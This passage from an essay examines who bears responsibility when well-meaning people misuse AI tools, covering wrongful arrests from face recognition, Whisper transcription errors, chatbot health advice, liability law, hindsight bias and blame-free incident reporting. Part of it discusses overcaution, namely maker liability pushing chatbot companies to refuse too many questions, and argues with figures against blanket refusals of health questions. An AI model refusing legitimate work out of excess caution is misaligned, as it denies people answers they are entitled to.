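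Editors of the AI Incident Database titled one entry "Alleged Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement", but in a collective entry they attributed misidentifications to the software's unreliability. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) includes both explanations. Its summary states that police relied solely on AI without checking alibis, but it counts the event as an incident because the system's errors "directly caused" the detentions.

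A false match is not clearly an error if the software is meant to produce leads rather than identify people. Yu and Wessler write that the technology is designed to find similar faces, most of which belong to the wrong person. On that view, the software that returned Kimberlee Williams's photograph worked as intended, and the failure began when police treated the result as an identification.

This explanation alone would understate vendors' responsibility. Studies have found higher rates of false matches for people of colour, women, and younger and older people, and most of the known wrongful arrests have been of Black people. Vendors can reduce those differences in error rates regardless of how police use the results. Hoffmann's category for failures of human oversight describes the detectives' part better than AI failure does, and coding each arrest under both would record the false match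 and the missing investigation.

### Warnings, contracts and enforceable rules

Police departments usually knew the limit on face recognition, since many had written it into their own policies. They could have enforced it by training detectives and refusing to approve warrant applications that rested on a match. The vendor's position is less clear. It can earn the same fee whether or not detectives use a match properly, so it may not profit directly from improper use, but it has little financial reason to look for it. In the Kimberlee Williams case, the police didn't know who had run the search, so they were unlikely to have known whose software it was.

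A vendor could put the limit in its contract and cut off a department that broke it. A contract term would have more force than a disclaimer, but the vendor would have to learn of the breach and be willing to lose a customer. OpenAI could have released Whisper under a licence that forbade medical use, though it would have struggled to detect violations by people running their own copies.

Technical limits suit Whisper better than face recognition software. A transcription product can skip stretches without speech, mark doubtful passages, and keep the recording so that a doctor can check a suspicious sentence. These measures work even if nobody in the hospital has read the model card. Face recognition software could withhold a name until the detective enters evidence from another source, but a detective in a hurry could enter almost anything. The limit also would not apply to police who receive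 a name from someone else. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system produced a match, as Burt reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026).

For the police, a rule at the warrant stage is more promising, because a judge must approve the application however the detective got the suspect's name. Detroit's settlement created such a rule, and Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has enacted similar protection. The rule works only if detectives disclose what they know. Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, alleges in his *First Amended Complaint* that the officer who sought the warrant did not mention that the image was poor. He says the officer also omitted licence plate records showing that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around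 the incident.

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to ID Tech, he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case continue. Woodruff, by contrast, lost her suit before trial.

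According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence department's policy already treated matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not protect him from arrest, but it may help him show that the detective should have known better. A similar warning from OpenAI could help an injured patient sue a medical software company. The patient could also ask whether OpenAI should have done more, since it knew enough about the risk to write the warning.

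## Arguments over who should answer for benign misuse

Whether OpenAI should have done more than publish a warning about Whisper depends on what makers, deployers and users owe each other. Some writers say responsibility lies with whoever departs from a tool's purpose. Others say the maker is responsible for harm it could foresee and easily prevent. Others would keep blame out of incident records.

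### The person who chooses the use

The case for holding users and deployers responsible is that they choose how the system is used. A hammer manufacturer doesn't answer for a customer who breaks a window with one. The maker of a general-purpose AI system can't list, let alone test, everything people will do with it, but each user knows what they are about to do with an answer. The man who bought sodium bromide knew he was going to eat it, but OpenAI may not have known.

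Another argument, based on incentives, is that if makers paid for every such harm, they would raise prices or withdraw useful functions, and careful users would pay for careless ones. Users who expected someone else to pay would also have less reason to check the AI's output. The point about checking is more convincing when the harm falls on other people, as when police arrest the wrong person, since hardly anyone would risk poisoning themselves for possible compensation.

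The title of a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, *Not the machine's fault: taxonomising AI failure as computational (mis)use*, expresses a similar view. But a company that applies a model to a task the model can't do has also misused computation, so "computational misuse" need not mean misuse by a private user.

Benhammou (2025), in *Beyond the prompt*, argues that developers and users share responsibility because safeguards alone can't make generative AI trustworthy. Benhammou borrows a list of ways in which delegating work to a machine can weaken human accountability, and concludes that individual users control only one of them, "acceptance through ignorance", which means relying on a system without understanding what it can do. But such ignorance weakens accountability because people who don't understand a system lack meaningful control over what it produces. It is odd to hold them accountable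 for that ignorance unless they had a fair chance to learn.

The main objection to user responsibility is that people can't guard against a limit they don't know about, while a maker can foresee common uses without foreseeing every use. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, make the point with two examples. If someone secretly builds a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you aren't to blame for the death. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you are to blame for the injury even if you refused to think about what would happen. Responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, not on what they intended or actually considered. Trusilo and Danks therefore conclude that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility when it ends up in armed conflict, even if they never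 wanted that use.

Defenders of user responsibility can fairly reply that AI has so many uses that a developer can foresee almost any of them in the abstract, so foreseeability may not limit the developer's responsibility at all. Trusilo and Danks partly answer this by allowing that developers may escape responsibility if they take steps to make the foreseeable outcome less likely. That test seems more workable than asking whether a developer predicted a particular use, because a court can examine what the developer did.

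In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) considers the harder case of AI agents whose behaviour nobody could have predicted in detail. Abungu argues that American courts should relax the foreseeability test in favour of injured people if a developer's own choices made unexpected outcomes more likely. Courts would do so mainly when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer broke that duty and whether the harm was too remote. A developer could therefore still win, but not simply by pointing out that its product was unpredictable.

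The argument for holding users responsible is strongest when they are organisations or professionals, such as police departments and lawyers. It is much weaker for someone at home who has no training, no duty to anyone else and no sign that a question is out of scope.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than the accidents.

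Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people ask a chatbot for a substitute for some household chemical, and that 100 of them fall ill at an average cost of $50,000. The total harm is $5 million. If each person spent a dollar's worth of time checking the answer, the checking would cost $10 million, twice the harm it could prevent. If the maker spent $500,000 on a specific warning that prevented 80 of the illnesses, it would avoid $4 million of harm, which makes the maker the cheapest cost avoider.

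American courts often use a related test for negligence, the Learned Hand formula. JOLT Digest applies it to companies that improperly deploy an AI system that works. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the chemical example, each user faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50,000, or an expected loss of 50 cents. Checking costs a dollar, so a user who doesn't check isn't negligent. Suppose that looking up a citation costs a lawyer $20 of time, that 1 in 100 citations is invented, and that filing an invented one costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50, so the lawyer should have checked.

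Courts rarely have such figures, so in 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking who was best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. For a popular chatbot, this will usually be the maker, which can see patterns across millions of conversations while each user sees only their own.

Credit cards show how holding a company responsible for misuse can work. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that American law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Some cardholders are no doubt careless, but a bank can stop far more fraud than its customers can.

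In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many AI products do not work as people assume, which is another reason to hold makers responsible. They reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in the AIAAIC repository in which a failure of the technology led to harm, and sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication. They think policymakers worry too much about what bad actors might do with powerful AI and too little about products that fail at ordinary work.

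Raji and colleagues class benign misuse under "unanticipated interactions", one of their categories of failure after deployment. Their example is the Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. Designers can pre-empt such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and Raji and colleagues write that "failure to do so creates a system that does not function properly". By this argument, some misuse counts as malfunction. The argument is persuasive for the photographs, since software can measure image quality and reject a bad picture. It would go too far if it covered every misuse, because no designer can write an error message for a use that looks exactly like a proper one.

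They use Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, to show how a maker can encourage the misuse it later complains about. In 2018, the ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with a set of mugshots at the default setting and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95 or 99 percent. But its own promotional material had used 80 or 85 percent, the advice to raise the threshold was hard to find in the manuals, and at least one police client said it did not know about the advice. Amazon could have changed the default for police at almost no cost.

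Raji and colleagues add that existing American law already covers much of this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The condition about avoidance suits benign misuse well because it depends on what an ordinary customer could have done, rather than on what the terms of service prohibited.

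### The moral crumple zone

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects to the way experts describe these harms in the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. They warned that malfunctions can cause serious harm "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe finds it unclear whose intentions and responsibilities matter. Lay users often can't recognise a malfunction, but developers can foresee a type of malfunction once they know it occurs. He argues that a description based on users' intentions could be read as assigning responsibility to the people least able to prevent the harm.

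A statement that users meant no harm seems more likely to excuse them than to accuse them, though either reading is possible. Dobbe is more convincing when he says that calling harm "unintended" leaves out whether the developer could have expected it.

He links the problem to the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving pilots who were used to automation to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion afterwards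 was about pilot error.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits a Tesla driver well, since the car does most of the driving and the driver takes the blame for the rest. It fits a private chatbot user less well. Nobody assigned the man with the bromide to supervise ChatGPT, and he lacked knowledge but had complete control over the last step, because he could have decided not to eat what he bought. The idea also describes how blame can be misplaced, which doesn't show that it was misplaced in a given case. The Air France pilots, for example, did make serious errors.

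The best objection to maker responsibility is that it could give makers bad incentives. A chatbot company that pays for every harmful answer, but earns nothing extra from an answer that saves someone's sight, has a reason to refuse too many questions. It may also prefer not to study how people misuse its product, because each study would add to the harms it could have foreseen.

Defenders of maker responsibility can partly answer both points. They ask makers to take only precautions that impose little burden, and refusing a useful answer imposes more than that once a court counts the user's loss. Ignorance doesn't excuse a company if the test is what it could have foreseen with reasonable effort. Makers and users can also share the cost. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how to divide liability when a person relies on an AI prediction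 and someone else may be hurt. In its model, the manufacturer chooses the system's accuracy and price, so a liability rule can affect both, as well as who pays after an accident.

### Records that leave blame out

People who want to prevent the next accident need to know how the last one happened, regardless of who should answer for it. Systems safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as the product of a whole system, including its software, operators, managers and rules. Dobbe uses her work to separate safety from reliability, a distinction that investigators will miss if they look only for a broken part. A highly reliable face recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. An unreliable weather model can be safe in aviation, because crews update its forecasts with live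 measurements and train for sudden changes.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a similar criticism of AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a system misbehaved or a person misused it. They wanted analysts to also consider structure, meaning the pressures and incentives that made that step likely. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking, partly because they felt pressure to make the ride look smooth beside competitors' cars.

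David Krueger, an AI researcher, criticized the same division in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. One of his complaints is that "accident" suggests bad luck, even when people knowingly took a risk. He was writing about threats to human survival, but the point applies to smaller harms. If a company releases a chatbot knowing that some people will take its medical answers too seriously, the resulting harm is not malicious misuse, but calling it an accident obscures the company's decision to take that risk.

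Records that mostly leave out blame already exist in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

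Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if a pilot broke a rule inadvertently and reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The system therefore uses intent to decide whom to protect, not to explain what happened.

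AI users have similar reasons to keep quiet. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* reports that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid judgement. A nurse might use a confidential reporting system to report an invented sentence in a patient's notes, and a bank employee might use it to report bad legal advice from a marketing model. The system would be less useful for private users, who often don't know that anything went wrong.

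Critics of this approach can reply that nobody can describe causes neutrally. Every accident has countless causes, and whoever picks a few for the record influences who gets blamed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call this "cause selection" and describe it as a critical first step in establishing liability. Classification schemes already select differently. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), human factors researchers locate failure in the structure of a person's action, while a scheme from Microsoft's security testers classifies failures by their effect on safe operation.

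The criticism is right, and it is a reason to record several causes while still separating them from blame. A coder can write that the user did not mention food, that the model's reply included no question about it, and that the maker had no specific warning in place, without deciding who should have acted differently. Courts can decide that later with better evidence. In transport, American law separates the two tasks by barring the NTSB's findings of probable cause from lawsuits for damages.

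More seriously, companies could exploit the arrangement. NASA's system protects individual pilots, who could lose their licences over an honest mistake. An AI company that received the same protection could report a known fault, leave it in place and avoid a penalty. A confidential system for AI should probably protect the people who report, including a company's own employees, but not the company itself.

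### Foreseeability before and after the harm

Holding makers responsible for foreseeable harm requires someone to judge, after an injury, what the maker could have expected before it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people do this. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates recordings with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

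One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors. They heard almost the same evidence, but also learned that the city had not hired anyone, that debris had caught under the bridge in its first winter, and that the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision.

Of the 25 participants who judged beforehand as planners, 6 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 who judged afterwards as jurors, 29 (57 percent) decided that the city should have done so. Most jurors found negligence in a choice that three quarters of the planners had made. About half of the jurors had also heard an instruction to think of ways events could have turned out differently, but it made no real difference. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58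 percent of the other jurors.

The groups were small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The participants were students who decided alone, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame than a committee meeting would. But other researchers have found the same effect. The Jury Expert describes a 1999 experiment about a railway accident in which 67 percent of participants found the company negligent afterwards, while 33 percent would have stopped its trains beforehand. Kneer and Skoczen's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants, in which a harmful outcome made the harm seem more probable and the person who caused it more negligent. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome considered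 the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

There may be a partial remedy. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from a different instruction for jurors.

Some of the shift is also reasonable. As *Hindsight Evidence* argues, an outcome can be evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose the planners thought the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 4 or 14 percent. The average, 9 percent, would be too low to justify an operator. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure three and a half times as likely as the lower one, and raises the average to about 12 percent. The jurors would be right that the risk was probably above 10 percent, but wrong to conclude that the city should have known it.

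Hindsight bias is a problem for holding makers responsible. A jury in a chatbot case hears about one terrible conversation, not the millions that ended well, so the danger will look more obvious to jurors than it did to the engineers. But hindsight also affects judgements about users. Anyone who knows that a man developed bromism from eating bromide will think he should have looked it up first, and anyone who knows that a citation was fake will find it suspicious. The bias makes both makers and users look careless, so it isn't a reason to prefer blaming users.

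The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the harm. Tesla's engineers had listed inattentive drivers among the misuses they expected, and OpenAI's software had flagged Adam Raine's messages while he was alive. Jurors can rely on these facts instead of imagining what each company could have foreseen. Private users seldom leave a comparable record of what they knew, although a chat log may contain a warning they ignored. Confidential reports of near misses would also help, because a dated report shows what people in the field knew at the time.

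### What prevention costs when the user means well

Makers often defend inaction by pointing out that restrictions would hurt legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and suggest a way to estimate it. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetent use, so they did not design their method for benign misuse.

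They multiply two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how much more a restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It is the share of misuses the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, multiplied by its average effect on a misuse divided by its average effect on a legitimate use. (Their verbal definition turns the fraction upside down, but their equation has misuse on top.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the legitimate value lost.

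The arithmetic also works for benign users, but the results can be very different. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people ask a chatbot a million health questions. A thousand of the answers would lead to harm averaging 100 units each, and the rest would be worth an average of 1 unit each. The value ratio is about 0.1. A chatbot that refused every health question would have a targetedness ratio of 1, since it would affect all conversations equally.

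Suppose the chatbot gives a specific warning instead. The warning appears in 90 percent of the dangerous conversations and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Where it appears, it prevents 80 percent of the harm in dangerous conversations and reduces the value of the answer by 2 percent in harmless ones. The targetedness ratio is 18 times 40, or 720.

| Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Ratio |
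|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every health question | 100,000 | 999,000 | 0.1 |
| Give a specific warning to benign users | 72,000 | 999 | 72 |
| Give the same warning to poisoners | None, or worse | 999 | 0 or below |

The warning works because benign users don't want to be harmed and will often change their plans when they learn of a danger. For a poisoner, it would only confirm that the method is dangerous. The 80 percent figure is optimistic, since people ignore warnings, especially if they see too many. But even a warning that prevented only 2 percent of the harm where it appeared would have a ratio of 1.8. The tradeoff is therefore a good argument against blanket refusals, but it doesn't justify omitting a specific warning or a question about what the user plans to do.

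Other measures are also more or less useful when the user means well. Anderljung and Hazell recommend keeping the details of some safeguards secret, as with the location of speed cameras, because malicious users who know the details can avoid them. For benign users, a maker should instead make a system's limits as visible as possible. Punishment may deter a fraudster, but it can't deter someone who doesn't know they are doing anything wrong. Closing the accounts of people who repeatedly ask about their symptoms would mostly deny access to sick people.

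The tradeoff is much harder to avoid when benign and malicious users ask the same question. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. This person may be a criminal or a security professional looking for weaknesses. A maker usually lacks the context to tell them apart, and the same explanation may keep one user safe and help another do damage. If the possible harm is large enough, the maker may be right to refuse both, and the benign user loses a useful answer because of what someone else might do with it.
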